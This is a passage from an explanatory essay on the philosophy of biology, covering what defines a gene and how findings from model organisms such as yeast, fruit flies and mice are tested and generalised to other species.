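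Kitcher accepts that a single naming ceremony may be a good model for the names of species. But a type specimen does only a small part of what a definition does. It determines which species has the name, but not where that species ends. To decide whether a newly caught fly belongs to that species, a taxonomist also needs some view of what makes two flies members of the same species.

### Which features of the fly matter?

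The main objection is that any sample belongs to many kinds at once. Kitcher credits this point to the philosopher John Dupré. Someone who points at a tiger to name its kind is also pointing at a carnivore, a mammal and a vertebrate. Pointing at more tigers won't help, because they are all mammals too. Kindi describes a related problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised about samples in general. A child who sees a piece of blue cloth and hears the word "blue" might think the word refers to the cloth's texture or shape.

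Suppose Morgan had held up his first white-eyed fly as an example of a mutant. The fly was also a male, an insect, and an animal raised in a bottle. Someone who had never heard the word couldn't tell which of these facts made it a mutant. "Gene" was even harder to explain by example, because nobody could see one. Geneticists had to point at an eye to talk about something in the egg or sperm. Two people could mean different things by the word and not notice, because they agreed completely about the fly.

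Part of the reply is that nobody learns a word from one act of pointing. The boy at the zoo also heard which birds were not swans. Kitcher argues that the person who names the tiger would refuse to apply the name to many other mammals and carnivores, and that the word refers to the kind that best fits the cases he would accept and refuse. Kindi, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, similarly argues that pupils learn how to follow a sample through training and by taking part in a practice, not from the sample alone.

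Experiments can help show which features of an example matter when the teacher doesn't know either. Morgan's first white-eyed fly was male, so being male could have been part of whatever he had found. He ruled that out by breeding white-eyed females, and further crosses ruled out other possibilities.

This reply is good, but accepting it means granting a lot to people who want definitions. Morgan could see that crosses were relevant only because he already took a gene to be something that parents pass on. That is a rough description, though it falls well short of necessary and sufficient conditions. Kitcher allows that partial descriptions like this can help settle which kind a sample stands for.

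The reply also assumes that the samples have something in common for experiments to find. Jade is a standard counterexample. People carved and traded it for thousands of years before chemists found that the name covered two different minerals, so experiments on samples could not have revealed a single underlying nature.

Kitcher also concedes that researchers in a young field, when they are very unsure what the real kinds are, can sometimes make faster progress by stating exactly what they mean. They might do this with an operational definition, which ties a word to a procedure for measuring or detecting something. Such a definition can help them collect data even if they later abandon it. So a researcher can reasonably ask colleagues in a new field for a working definition.

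But definitions have a version of the same problem. If a teacher defines a horse as a large four-legged animal with a mane, the pupil has to know what a mane is. The teacher can explain "mane" in other words, but eventually has to show the pupil something. Kindi concludes that it is a mistake to set examples against rules, since people learn rules from examples and need examples to apply them.

### Several meanings of "gene"

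Experiments sometimes narrow down what a word could refer to but still leave more than one candidate. Kitcher argues that geneticists were always referring to pieces of chromosomes, though not always to the same pieces. He includes geneticists who doubted that genes had anything to do with chromosomes, because pieces of chromosomes produced the results of their crosses and so best explain why they said what they did.

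Kitcher's example is the white and eosin eye-colour mutations, which Sturtevant placed at one position on his map. Kitcher thinks that when Sturtevant called them versions of one gene in 1913, he meant by "gene" a piece of chromosome within which crossing over cannot happen. If so, Sturtevant was mistaken, because a large enough sample of flies would probably have separated the two mutations. Later geneticists used white and eosin as a standard example of how one gene can vary. They used nearly the same words as Sturtevant, but they were right, because by "gene" they meant a piece of chromosome that covered both mutations.

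Kitcher uses "reference potential" for the set of ways in which a community is prepared to fix what a word refers to. He thinks that scientists try to refer to what their colleagues refer to, to real kinds in nature, and to things they can specify. These aims can conflict, and a scientist may give priority to different ones at different times. The reference potential of "gene" grew as people followed different aims, and from about 1920 this caused more and more trouble.

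Benzer's cistron removed much of the ambiguity because his complementation test gave geneticists an explicit description of the gene that fit much of what they had already said about it. But the result of the test can depend on which trait they look at. Some mutants are "leaky", meaning their damaged protein still partly works. Two leaky mutations in one gene can together produce an organism that looks normal, which would lead geneticists using the test to wrongly assign them to different genes. A biochemist who examined the proteins might see that both were abnormal.

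Kitcher thinks there are several natural ways to divide up a chromosome, and that the best one depends on the function a biologist wants to study. Goldschmidt had argued that there was no correct division, and his opponents had insisted that there was one. Kitcher thinks both sides were wrong. The remaining ambiguity doesn't worry him because biologists can always describe the DNA itself if they start to misunderstand each other. That was a good reason for tolerance in 1982, but the geneticists of the 1930s had no similar way to clear up misunderstandings.

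### What a concept is for

Kitcher's account doesn't explain why one meaning of "gene" became more popular than another. In *How Are Biology Concepts Used and Transformed?*, Brigandt explains this by what biologists wanted to use the concept for. Early geneticists were studying how traits pass from one generation to the next, so they identified genes by their effects on traits. Molecular biologists wanted to know how a cell makes a particular protein, so they needed to think of a gene as a sequence of DNA. Medical geneticists still use the older concept when they talk about a gene "for" breast cancer, by which they may mean any of several sequences that raise the risk.

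Brigandt also describes concepts, such as "evolutionary novelty", that are useful mainly because they give biologists something to explain. Biologists use this term for traits that are new in kind, such as the limbs that evolved from the fins of fish, but they disagree about how to define it. Fingers and toes looked like a clear case of novelty until some biologists used patterns of gene activity in fish fins, among other evidence, to argue that fish have corresponding structures. There may be no sharp line between a new trait and a modified old one.

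Biologists can ask how the limb evolved even if they disagree about whether it was truly novel, because hardly any of the work depends on the answer. They first need evolutionary trees and fossils to establish which structures changed into which. They can then look for the changes in embryonic development that were responsible. They do need to agree that the limb is worth explaining, and a shared example is enough for that.

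Classification, however, does require a precise definition, according to Brigandt. Polar bears can interbreed with Alaskan brown bears. If a species is a group of populations that can interbreed with each other but not with outsiders, the two are arguably one species, and a species would not go extinct if every polar bear died. A conservation agency can't leave that question open while research continues. So whether an agreed example can replace a definition depends partly on whether people are trying to explain the clear cases or have to classify every case.

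The set of agreed examples also has to change as scientists learn more. Drawing on cases from genetics, the philosopher Lindley Darden pointed out in *Exemplars, Abstractions, and Anomalies* (1995) that a theory can take the form of a set of solved problems (exemplars) or an abstract pattern with blanks to fill in. For the lac operon, the pattern might be that protein A stops the cell from using gene B until substance C removes A. Darden observed that some anomalies, or results that don't fit the theory, turn out to be normal examples of a pattern the theory had left out. Scientists can then add a new exemplar and keep the old ones.

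Englesberg's work on arabinose eventually led biologists to treat activation by a protein as a second standard kind of gene regulation, alongside repression. If they had defined gene regulation as the work of repressors, they would have had to change the definition first. Many were slow to believe him even without such a definition.

### What entitles biologists to generalise from one species?

Everyone can agree that the white-eyed fly is a mutant without knowing whether mice inherit eye colour the same way. Philosophers disagree about how results from a model organism support conclusions about other species, and about what evidence a biologist should have before generalising.

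Ankeny and Leonelli treat model organisms as models that represent other organisms. They emphasise the work researchers do to sustain this role, such as standardising strains, sharing data and training newcomers. They call such a combination of skills, materials, institutions and norms a "repertoire", and model organism communities are one of their main examples. A repertoire resembles Kuhn's paradigm in the broad sense, but the people who share one need not share a theory, and another group can adopt it for a different project.

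On this account, biologists who want to generalise need results they can compare across laboratories and species, and much of a repertoire exists to provide such results. Bolker's objection to relying on a community's beliefs also applies here, because a good repertoire is not evidence that worms resemble people.

Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, think that a model organism is a specimen of a wider class. They contrast it with the equations that the mathematician Vito Volterra devised in the 1920s. His son-in-law had noticed that predatory fish in the Adriatic became relatively more common during the First World War, when fishing almost stopped. Volterra's model, in modern notation, is

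*dV/dt = rV − aVP* and *dP/dt = baVP − mP*.

*V* is the number of prey and *P* is the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate *r*, and the predators die at rate *m*. Predators catch prey at a rate set by *a* and turn them into new predators with efficiency *b*. Over time, there are on average *m/ab* prey and *r/a* predators. Fishing that removes both kinds at rate *f* lowers *r* to *r − f* and raises *m* to *m + f*, so the average number of prey rises and the average number of predators falls. When fishing stops, the average number of predators rises again.

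Volterra knew everything in his model because he had put it there. To apply it to real fish, he had to judge whether they shared its main features. Biologists don't know everything that is in a fly, and they often use it to learn about animals they haven't examined. Levy and Currie therefore think biologists are doing something closer to drawing a conclusion about a population from a sample. To do that, biologists need a reason to believe the sample is representative.

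Circumstantial evidence can suggest that an example is representative. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a squid nerve fibre produces an electrical pulse by letting first sodium and then potassium through its membrane. Other researchers had already found that changing the amounts of sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and even algae. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the basic mechanism might be the same in these organisms. The earlier results didn't prove this, but they gave some reason to treat the squid as typical.

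Common ancestry can also justify generalising from an example to its relatives. Nobody has measured how fast a living colossal squid uses energy, so Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated it in 2010 from smaller squid of the same family, assuming that the whole family had inherited a similar metabolism. They concluded that the animal needs far less food than other top predators in the southern oceans and probably waits for its prey. Levy and Currie argue that Morgan generalised from flies in the same way. They add that this kind of inference is nearly unique to biology, though linguists do something similar with families of languages.

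On the specimen account, a biologist needs evidence about the class as a whole, including how closely its members are related and whether the trait tends to be conserved in evolution. Levy and Currie think that more basic mechanisms are usually safer to generalize from. She should also ask how the specimen was chosen, because findings from an unrepresentative one apply to fewer species.

Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, argue that a whole organism is a carrier from which researchers can build many models, rather than a model itself. Each model consists of the part of the organism that researchers single out and the interpretation they give it. A mouse can carry a model of the immune system and a model of cancer at the same time, and each may apply to a different range of species. In one hypothetical case, three models built from the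 same animal apply respectively to the mouse family, to mammals and to all animals.

Biologists therefore need separate evidence for the scope of each model, even when the models use the same organism. Success with a mouse model of immunity is weak evidence for a mouse model of cancer. Whether the mouse is a good model depends on what it is being used to model.

This last account and the specimen account seem compatible. Levy and Currie say that how far a result generalises depends on the trait, and a biologist could accept that a model organism is a carrier while relying on common ancestry to decide how far each model applies. For example, common ancestry is a good reason to expect mice to inherit an X chromosome much as flies do, but not to expect them to mature in ten days, as flies do.

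## How did biologists test whether a finding in one organism held in another?

Common ancestry gives biologists a reason to expect yeast and people to control cell division in the same way, but they still have to test this. They have often done so by moving a gene from one species into another to see whether it still works. Sleep can't be tested this way because it isn't a gene. To find out whether flies sleep, biologists listed what sleeping mammals have in common and looked for the same things in flies.

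### Rescuing yeast with a human gene

In the 1970s the British geneticist Paul Nurse looked for the genes that control cell division by searching for mutants that couldn't divide. He worked on fission yeast, a rod-shaped fungus that grows longer and then splits in the middle, and that is only distantly related to baker's yeast. Nurse and Hayles (2019), in *Using genetics to understand biology*, explain that this search is difficult because almost any serious damage stops a cell from dividing. Nurse therefore picked out cells that kept growing without dividing, which he could recognise under the microscope by their length. He also chose mutants that failed only at high temperatures, so that he could keep them alive at lower ones.

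One gene, *cdc2*, soon looked more important than the rest. Some mutations in it stopped cells from dividing, but another made them divide early, while they were still small. A cell needs many genes to divide, but changes to most of them would never make it divide sooner, so Nurse concluded that *cdc2* helped set the timing. Later experiments showed that a cell needed the gene twice, once to start copying its DNA and again to start separating the copies.

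Nurse's laboratory then looked for the same gene, *cdc2*, in humans. His Nobel lecture, *Cyclin Dependent Kinases and Cell Cycle Control* (Nurse, 2001), describes how his colleague Melanie Lee first searched for human genes with a similar sequence. The gene encodes a protein kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to other proteins, and humans have at least 500 of these. Lee found human kinases, but she couldn't tell whether any of them was the counterpart of *cdc2*.

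She then introduced a large collection of human genes, each on a small ring of DNA, into fission yeast whose *cdc2* failed at high temperatures, so that different cells received different genes. At high temperatures, cells whose human gene could not replace *cdc2* grew long without dividing. A few others divided and formed colonies, and she recovered the human DNA from those. This was Benzer's complementation test, except that the working copy of the gene came from another species. *Complementation used to clone a human homologue of the fission yeast* (Lee and Nurse, 1987) concluded that yeast and humans probably share parts of the mechanism that controls cell division.

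Nurse recalls a tense month or so in which they ruled out less interesting explanations. The yeast's own gene might have mutated back to normal, or a stray piece of yeast DNA might have got into the human collection. But cells that lost the ring with the human gene stopped dividing and grew long again, which they would not have done if their own gene had recovered. The rescuing gene wasn't a stray yeast gene either, because its sequence encoded a protein only 63 percent identical to the yeast protein. That is still a remarkable similarity between species whose ancestors separated at least a billion years ago.

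A foreign gene could also help a sick cell in some general way, without doing the missing gene's job. *Identification of the C. elegans anaphase promoting complex subunit Cdc26* describes a control for this. A roundworm gene restored normal growth to baker's yeast that lacked one part of a protein complex involved in cell division, but it did not help yeast that lacked a different part. The worm gene therefore seems to have replaced one specific part.

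Even a specific rescue does not show what the gene does in its own species. Nurse and his colleagues speculated that the human gene acted at both points in the cell's life, as *cdc2* does in fission yeast. They were only half right, because animal cells normally use a different but related kinase when they start to copy their DNA. *A new human p34 protein kinase, CDK2* (1991) reported that a second human gene could also rescue baker's yeast with a defect in its version of *cdc2*. The rescue experiments alone could not show how human cells split the job between the two kinases.

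Some of the best evidence that the mechanism was shared came from frogs. Biochemists had purified a factor that makes immature frog eggs begin to divide, and Nurse's group helped show that one of its two proteins was the frog counterpart of the yeast protein. The geneticists had found the protein through mutant yeast and the biochemists through its effect on eggs, so neither group had relied on the other's assumptions.

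### How many human genes work in yeast?

*From beer to breadboards* describes an earlier rescue, in 1985, in which a gene that was part mammalian and part yeast rescued yeast cells that lacked their own *RAS* genes, whose human counterparts are often mutated in cancers. But one success doesn't show how often other rescues would work, especially since researchers tend to publish successes. To estimate that fairly, researchers had to test many genes in the same way.

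In 2015, Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether human genes could do the work of their counterparts in baker's yeast. They chose genes that yeast can't live without and that have exactly one counterpart in humans, since a duplicate could hide the effect of losing a gene. They put the human gene into the yeast, removed or disabled the yeast's own gene, and watched whether the cells kept growing. They had already checked that cells with neither gene grew badly or died. Some human genes were toxic to yeast, but the researchers could usually prevent this by making the cells produce less of the protein.

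The human version worked for 176 of the 414 genes that gave clear results, or 43 percent. Adding results that others had already published raised the total to 200 of 424, or 47 percent, the share Science News reported.

Genes were easier to swap when more than half of the amino acids in their human and yeast proteins matched than when fewer than a fifth did. Most pairs fell in between, where similarity was a poor guide. A much better predictor was which other proteins a gene's product worked with. Human genes replaced 17 of 19 yeast genes in the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol in humans and a similar substance in yeast). But none of the human genes tested from two protein complexes that start the copying of DNA could replace their yeast counterparts.

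Yeast and humans both use these complexes to start copying their DNA, so the genes do the same job in both. The human genes probably failed in yeast because the proteins in each species have changed together and no longer fit those of the other. For example, the proteasome, a barrel-shaped complex in which cells break down unwanted proteins, has a wall of four stacked rings. Every human gene the team could test for the outer rings worked in yeast, but most of those for the inner rings did not. The team made one of the failed inner-ring proteins work by changing a single amino acid. The altered protein apparently didn't need to work as an enzyme, as long as it fitted into the ring.

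So a successful replacement is much more informative than a failed one. The 47 percent figure covers only essential genes with one clear counterpart, and the test was whether the yeast could grow in a laboratory, so the figure isn't the share of discoveries about yeast that apply to people. A human protein may pass that test and still have other functions in the human body that yeast doesn't need.

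### From four-winged flies to mice

Yeast can't be used to study how an embryo forms a head at one end and a tail at the other. Fruit fly geneticists had studied this using mutants with body parts in the wrong places. *Hox Transcription Factors* describes flies that grow a second pair of wings because a defective *Ultrabithorax* gene makes one body segment develop like the segment in front of it. Flies in which the gene *Antennapedia* is active in the head grow legs where their antennae should be. Both are Hox genes, which determine what each region of the body becomes. The fly has eight, and their order along the chromosome matches the order of the body regions they affect.

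In 1984 biologists noticed that several of these genes contained nearly the same stretch of about 180 units of DNA. They used this stretch to search the DNA of other animals and found similar genes in frogs, mice and humans. Mammals have 39 Hox genes in four clusters, whose order again matches the body from head to tail. According to *Hox genes and evolution*, later studies showed that the genes have a similar role in vertebrates. This was surprising because flies and mice have such different bodies, and because other aspects of fly development have turned out to be unusual even among insects.

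Biologists tested the similarity by putting vertebrate Hox genes into flies. In 1990 Jarema Malicki and colleagues made flies produce the protein from a mouse Hox gene throughout their bodies, and the flies grew parts of legs in place of antennae, much as they do when *Antennapedia* is active in the wrong place. The mouse gene affected which structure grew in a given place, but the fly's own genes built it, so the legs were fly legs. Researchers later used a chicken gene to make up for the loss of its counterpart in flies, which is closer to what Lee did with yeast. *Diversification and Functional Evolution of HOX Proteins* treats such experiments as evidence that Hox genes have marked out body regions for more than 600 million years.

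Research on mice seemed for a while to count against the conservation of Hox gene function, because mice that lacked a Hox gene often looked almost normal. *Time Space Translation* attributes this to the mouse's four Hox clusters, whose genes overlap in function, so one can cover for the loss of another. The effects can be dramatic when researchers disable all the corresponding genes together, because the function had been conserved but extra copies of the genes hid it.

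The proteins have also changed in some respects. *Dissecting the evolutionary role of the Hox gene proboscipedia* describes insect and vertebrate Hox proteins as interchangeable only "to some extent". The part that binds DNA has changed very little, but there is evidence that other parts have taken on new functions.

### Do flies sleep?

Physiologists usually identify sleep in mammals by recording the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG). *Drosophila as a Model to Study the Relationship Between Sleep, Plasticity, and Memory* points out that this evidence is hard to get from a fly. Until 2000 it was unclear whether a motionless fly was asleep or just inactive. *25 years of Drosophila “Sleep genes”* reports that the biologists Taylor and Kalmus described long daily periods of rest in a related fly species in 1954 but did not connect them to sleep in mammals.

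Irene Tobler, a sleep researcher who studied invertebrates, summarised criteria for identifying sleep from behaviour alone. A sleeping animal is still, often in a typical posture, but can wake quickly, unlike one that is paralysed or in a coma. It has a raised arousal threshold, meaning that it takes a stronger stimulus to get a reaction from it than from an animal that is only resting. Researchers also look for recovery sleep, in which an animal kept awake makes up for the lost sleep later, because this would not happen if stillness depended only on the time of day.

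Two groups applied these criteria to the fruit fly in 2000. Hendricks, Finn and colleagues (2000), in *Rest in Drosophila is a sleep-like state*, observed that flies went to a preferred place at a particular time of day and stayed still for up to 157 minutes, hardly responding to their surroundings. When the researchers kept disturbing them, the flies became progressively harder to keep active, and afterwards they rested more than usual.

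Paul Shaw and colleagues measured flies' arousal threshold by exposing them to vibrations of different strengths. Flies that had just been moving usually responded to weak vibrations. Those that had been still for five minutes or more mostly ignored weak vibrations but reacted to strong ones, which showed that they could still wake up. After a night without rest, flies rested more the next day.

These results let researchers count any five minutes without movement as sleep. They already had equipment for studying daily rhythms, in which a fly walks up and down a glass tube and breaks an infrared beam each time it passes the middle. With the five-minute rule, they could use the same equipment to measure sleep in large numbers of flies.

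Recovery sleep is the hardest criterion to test fairly. Experimenters usually have to shake a fly to keep it awake, and the fly might rest more the next day because the shaking exhausted or injured it. One control is to shake other flies equally hard when they would be awake anyway. If only the flies that lost sleep rest more afterwards, the shaking alone can't explain the extra rest.

### Sleep without a brain

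Researchers also applied the criteria to animals much simpler than flies. In 2017 Ravi Nath and colleagues studied *Cassiopea*, a jellyfish that lies upside down on the sea floor and pulses. It has a net of nerve cells but no brain. At night it pulsed about a third less often than by day, but it sped up if the researchers gave it food. To test arousal, they lifted jellyfish off the bottom and suddenly took away the support. At night the jellyfish took longer to start swimming back down, but when the researchers repeated the test soon afterwards, the jellyfish reacted as quickly as by day. Jellyfish that were disturbed by jets of water during the night were less active the next day.

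*Hydra*, a tiny freshwater relative of jellyfish, fits the criteria less well. Hiroyuki Kanaya and colleagues reported in 2020 that it has periods of stillness and needs to make up for lost ones. But these periods follow a cycle of about four hours and have no daily rhythm of their own. *The use of Drosophila to study sleep impairments in stimulant use disorder* includes control by a daily clock among the usual hallmarks of sleep, so on a strict reading *Hydra* doesn't qualify. Kanaya and colleagues called this stillness a "sleep-like state", much as Hendricks and colleagues did with the fly.

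The criteria for sleep had already changed by then. Physiologists had recognised human sleep by its brain waves, but biologists dropped this criterion so that they could study animals in which brain waves couldn't be recorded. This was reasonable, but the people who drew up the new list had to decide which features of a sleeping mammal mattered, and no experiment on *Hydra* can show that they chose correctly.

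### One word for several states

A checklist could group quite different states under one word, as "jade" once covered two minerals. There is some evidence of this in fruit flies. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* argues that the five-minute rule made sense as long as researchers thought of fly sleep as a single state, but that flies probably have more than one. When experimenters tested flies repeatedly over a period of rest, they found that the flies moved between lighter and deeper sleep and slept more lightly in the daytime.

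*Experimentally induced active and quiet sleep engage non-overlapping transcriptional programs in Drosophila* compared flies put to sleep with a drug and flies put to sleep by switching on certain nerve cells in the brain. Flies look asleep either way, but with the second method their brains can be as active as when they are awake. The two methods also changed the activity of different sets of genes. A researcher who only counted five-minute pauses in movement would have missed these differences.

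But this doesn't show that flies don't sleep, because human sleep also includes very different states. During dreaming sleep, for example, the human brain can look almost awake. So two researchers could report contradictory results about "sleep" because they had studied different kinds of it.

The usual reply to the worry about checklists is that fly sleep and mammalian sleep share more than behaviour. Adenosine promotes sleep, and Hendricks and colleagues found that drugs acting on a mammalian adenosine receptor changed how much flies rested in the same way they change how much mammals sleep. In Shaw's experiments, caffeine kept flies active, while an antihistamine that makes people drowsy made the flies rest more.

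Genes provided similar evidence. Kazuhiko Kume and colleagues found a mutant fly that rested unusually little and named it *fumin*, Japanese for "insomnia". The mutation was in the gene for a protein that clears dopamine, one of the chemicals that keep mammals awake. *The NMDA Receptor Promotes Sleep in the Fruit Fly, Drosophila melanogaster* credits this and later evidence with persuading researchers to write "*Drosophila* sleep" instead of the more cautious "sleep-like state". Brain recordings also seem to support the change. *Current Evidence for Sleep States in Drosophila* describes several studies that found less electrical activity in the brains of resting flies, and one that found slow waves somewhat like those of sleeping mammals.

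This reply is fairly convincing for flies because several kinds of evidence agree, though no single piece would be enough. For example, dopamine also affects movement, so a fly with too much of it might be restless for reasons that have little to do with sleep.

The evidence for sleep is less convincing in *Hydra*. Kanaya and colleagues found that melatonin, which promotes sleep in people, also made *Hydra* rest more, but so did dopamine, which has the opposite effect in flies and mammals. *Hydra* may sleep, and evolution may have later changed what dopamine does, or it may have a different kind of rest that happens to use some of the same chemicals. Biologists can't tell which from the behavioural criteria, because these only measure how closely an animal's rest resembles mammalian sleep, and two animals could meet all of them through different mechanisms.

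A replacement test could show that a *Hydra* gene can do the same job in fly sleep as the fly's own version. That would be good evidence that the two animals share a part, but many genes that affect sleep also have other jobs, and an animal could have the part without sleeping. Even a complete match between genes would be far from showing that a treatment that works in mice will work in patients.

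## When did the standard organism turn out to be the unusual one?

Biologists sometimes checked an established finding in more species and discovered that their standard organism was the exception. Usually they concluded that the finding applied to fewer species than they had thought. Occasionally they also had to change the concept, most famously that of the gene.

### Split genes

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into messenger RNA, then reads the RNA three chemical units at a time and adds one amino acid for each triplet. In the 1960s, experiments on bacteria and their viruses showed that the messenger RNA matched the gene from end to end. Most molecular biologists therefore pictured a gene as one continuous stretch of DNA.

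Animal cells didn't quite fit this picture. They keep their DNA in a nucleus, and *The discovery of archaea* recounts that the RNA inside the nucleus was up to ten times as long as the messenger RNA outside it. Experiments showed that cells made the short molecules from the long ones, but didn't explain why the sizes were so different.

Two laboratories, led by Richard Roberts and Phillip Sharp, solved the puzzle in 1977 while working on something else. They were studying adenovirus, which causes colds and relies on human cells to read its genes. RNA sticks to DNA with a matching sequence, so they mixed the virus's messenger RNA with its DNA and used an electron microscope to see where the two attached. *Regulation of Human Adenovirus Alternative RNA Splicing* describes the result. One end of the messenger RNA hung loose, as expected, because cells add an extra tail there. The other end also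 hung loose, and it consisted of three short segments that matched three separate places on the viral DNA. The cell had copied the whole region into RNA, cut out the parts in between and joined the rest.

Within about a year, other biologists had found interrupted genes in rabbits, chickens and mice, so they were not peculiar to viruses. Most human genes are interrupted, some very heavily. The gene for dystrophin, a muscle protein, is more than two million units long, but its finished messenger RNA is only about 14,000 units long.

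In 1978 Walter Gilbert, who had helped isolate the lac repressor, named the parts that cells keep "exons" and the parts they cut out "introns". He also proposed replacing Benzer's cistron with a longer unit that included both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the concept then became more complicated, because cells can join the exons of one gene in different combinations to make several proteins, and in some organisms they join exons from different chromosomes. Biologists therefore had to give up the idea that each gene was a single stretch of DNA responsible for a single protein chain.

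So biologists changed the concept of the gene and limited the older picture mainly to bacteria. *E. coli* had been a fair example of a bacterium, but bacteria are very distantly related to animals, and nobody had yet been able to examine an animal gene closely. Baker's yeast would also have been misleading, because only about 5 percent of its genes have introns.

### Operons and the genetic code

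Biologists also hoped that the lac operon would explain how animals develop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they immediately saw Jacob and Monod's model as a possible explanation for why muscle and nerve cells, which have essentially the same genes, use different ones.

They were partly right, because animal cells do control genes with proteins that attach to DNA. But an operon is a row of genes that a cell copies into a single messenger RNA, and most animal genes aren't arranged like that. For example, the genes for the two kinds of protein chain in human haemoglobin are on different chromosomes. The DNA that controls an animal gene can be hundreds of thousands of base pairs away from it. Animal DNA is also wound tightly around proteins, so many genes stay off until something opens up the DNA, whereas the lac genes stay off because a repressor blocks them.

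The roundworm is unusual among the standard animals because roughly 15 percent of its genes are in operons. But its cells cut the long messenger RNA copied from each operon into a separate one for each gene before making the proteins. Biologists therefore reserved the word "operon" mainly for bacteria, and kept the more general idea that some genes make products that control others.

That idea had already strained the definition of a gene. Falk (2009), in *What Is True for E. coli Is Not True for the Elephant*, points out that Jacob and Monod began their 1961 paper with a "structural gene" that determines a protein's structure. They then discussed genes that did not fit this description, including the gene for the repressor, which they thought might be RNA.

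The genetic code came closest to confirming Monod's saying about the elephant. By 1967 biologists had a complete table of which triplet stands for which amino acid, worked out largely with extracts of *E. coli*, and it seemed to apply to all living things. Francis Crick suggested a reason in 1968. A cell that began to read one triplet differently would change nearly all its proteins at once and almost certainly die, so the code had been frozen since early in the history of life.

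In 1979 researchers in Cambridge found an exception in human mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with most of its energy and have a little DNA of their own. The triplet UGA means "stop" in *E. coli*, but human mitochondria read it as the amino acid tryptophan. In 1985 biologists reported that *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism, reads the other two stop triplets as the amino acid glutamine. Some yeasts, including *Candida albicans*, which causes thrush, read a leucine triplet as serine.

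Crick's argument seems to have been mostly right. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 proteins, so a change in its code does much less damage than a change in the code for a whole cell. Biologists now know of about two dozen variant codes, most of which differ from the usual one in only a few triplets. They now call the usual code "standard" instead of universal, but they didn't need to change what they meant by a genetic code.

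### A gene for the head end

The three other cases come from eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. In the 1980s fruit fly geneticists found a gene called *bicoid* that determines which end of the embryo becomes the head. The mother places *bicoid* RNA at the front of the egg. As *Maternal Co-ordinate Gene Regulation and Axis Polarity in the Scuttle Fly* explains, the Bicoid protein spreads from there, with progressively less of it towards the back. It can spread easily because the early fly embryo is one large cell with many nuclei. The nuclei switch on different genes depending on how much Bicoid reaches them. An embryo without Bicoid has no head or thorax and grows a second tail end instead.

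*Bicoid* became a textbook example of how an embryo gets its head-to-tail axis, but most insects don't have the gene. Liu, Onal and colleagues (2018) report in *Ancient mechanisms for the evolution of the bicoid homeodomain's function* that it is unique to one large group of flies and arose more than 140 million years ago, when an older gene was duplicated. That older gene was descended from a Hox gene, part of a highly conserved family. Beetles, wasps and midges use a similar network of genes to form the axis, but different genes control that network.

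Liu and colleagues inferred the DNA-binding part of the protein as it was before and after the duplication, and put reconstructed versions into flies that lacked *bicoid*. Changing one amino acid in the older version accounted for almost all of the difference in which DNA sequences the two versions bound. But the changed protein switched on only a few of Bicoid's target genes, and the embryos recovered very little of their front end, though a second change restored more of it.

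In *Embryo polarity in moth flies and mosquitoes relies on distinct old genes*, Yoon, Klomp and colleagues (2019) looked for what does *bicoid*'s job in flies that lack it. They cut one-hour-old moth fly embryos in half and compared the RNA at the two ends. The RNA most concentrated at the front came from *odd-paired*, a gene that fruit flies also have but use later, when the body is divided into segments. Embryos grew a tail at each end when the researchers destroyed this RNA, and two heads when they injected extra *odd-paired* RNA at the back.

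Injecting the fruit fly's version of *odd-paired* at the back also produced two-headed moth flies, once the researchers had adjusted the RNA so that moth fly cells would make enough of the protein. The gene could therefore take over the job without a new kind of protein; the mother only had to put its RNA at the front of the egg early on. Yoon and colleagues found that two groups of mosquitoes use two other genes for this job, and earlier work had found yet another in a midge.

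In this case, biologists narrowed their claim. They now call *bicoid* the fruit fly's "anterior determinant", a term for whichever gene specifies the head end in a given fly. The term also works for moth flies and mosquitoes because it refers to what the gene does. But researchers who want to know what insects inherited from their common ancestor now often turn to another species. *Six3 demarcates the anterior-most developing brain region in bilaterian animals* added experiments on a beetle because evolution is known to have modified how the fruit fly forms its axis.

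### The ends of fly chromosomes

The enzymes that copy DNA can't copy a chromosome all the way to its end, so chromosomes would get shorter with each cell division if nothing replaced the lost DNA. In the mid-1980s Carol Greider and Elizabeth Blackburn discovered an enzyme in *Tetrahymena*, now called telomerase, that replaces it. Telomerase contains a short piece of RNA, which it uses as a template to add the same short DNA sequence repeatedly to the end of the chromosome. Human chromosomes end in thousands of copies of the sequence TTAGGG. Biologists found similar repeats in plants and fungi, and it looked as though nearly all eukaryotes maintained their chromosomes this way.

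Fruit flies don't maintain their chromosome ends the way most organisms do. In the late 1980s, researchers followed broken fly chromosomes that had lost their normal ends and found that they shortened by about 75 base pairs per generation. Occasionally one gained several thousand base pairs at once. The added DNA was a retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that multiplies when the cell copies it into RNA and an enzyme copies the RNA back into DNA somewhere else. Most retrotransposons insert themselves in many places and can damage genes, but the fly has a few kinds that attach to chromosome ends and replace the DNA lost there.

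Many other insects have telomerase, but flies and mosquitoes seem to have lost it in a common ancestor. Biologists narrowed the claim about telomerase but kept the concept of a telomere, the protective end of a chromosome. Hermann Muller had coined the word in 1938 while working on fruit flies. He had broken their chromosomes with X-rays and could not recover flies with simple broken ends, so he concluded that natural ends must be special in some way, though he didn't know what they were made of. If biologists had later defined a telomere as a row of repeats made by telomerase, the definition would have excluded fruit flies.

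### A defence that baker's yeast lost

Cells use RNA interference to silence genes. The process begins with double-stranded RNA, which often comes from a virus or a retrotransposon. *Xrn1p acts at multiple steps in the budding-yeast RNAi pathway* describes how an enzyme called Dicer cuts this RNA into pieces about 21 to 23 nucleotides long. A protein called Argonaute binds a piece, discards one strand and keeps the other as a guide. Argonaute then cuts messenger RNA that matches the guide, so the cell can't use it to make protein. Biologists also use RNA interference as a tool, as Yoon and colleagues did to destroy the *odd-paired* RNA in their moth flies.

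Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and their colleagues showed in 1998 that double-stranded RNA can silence matching genes in roundworms, an effect called RNA interference. Plant biologists had seen signs of something similar by 1990, when they gave petunias an extra copy of a pigment gene and some of the flowers came out white. Biologists later found RNA interference in many animals, plants and fungi, including fission yeast. But baker's yeast, whose genes were easier to manipulate than almost any other eukaryote's, doesn't have it.

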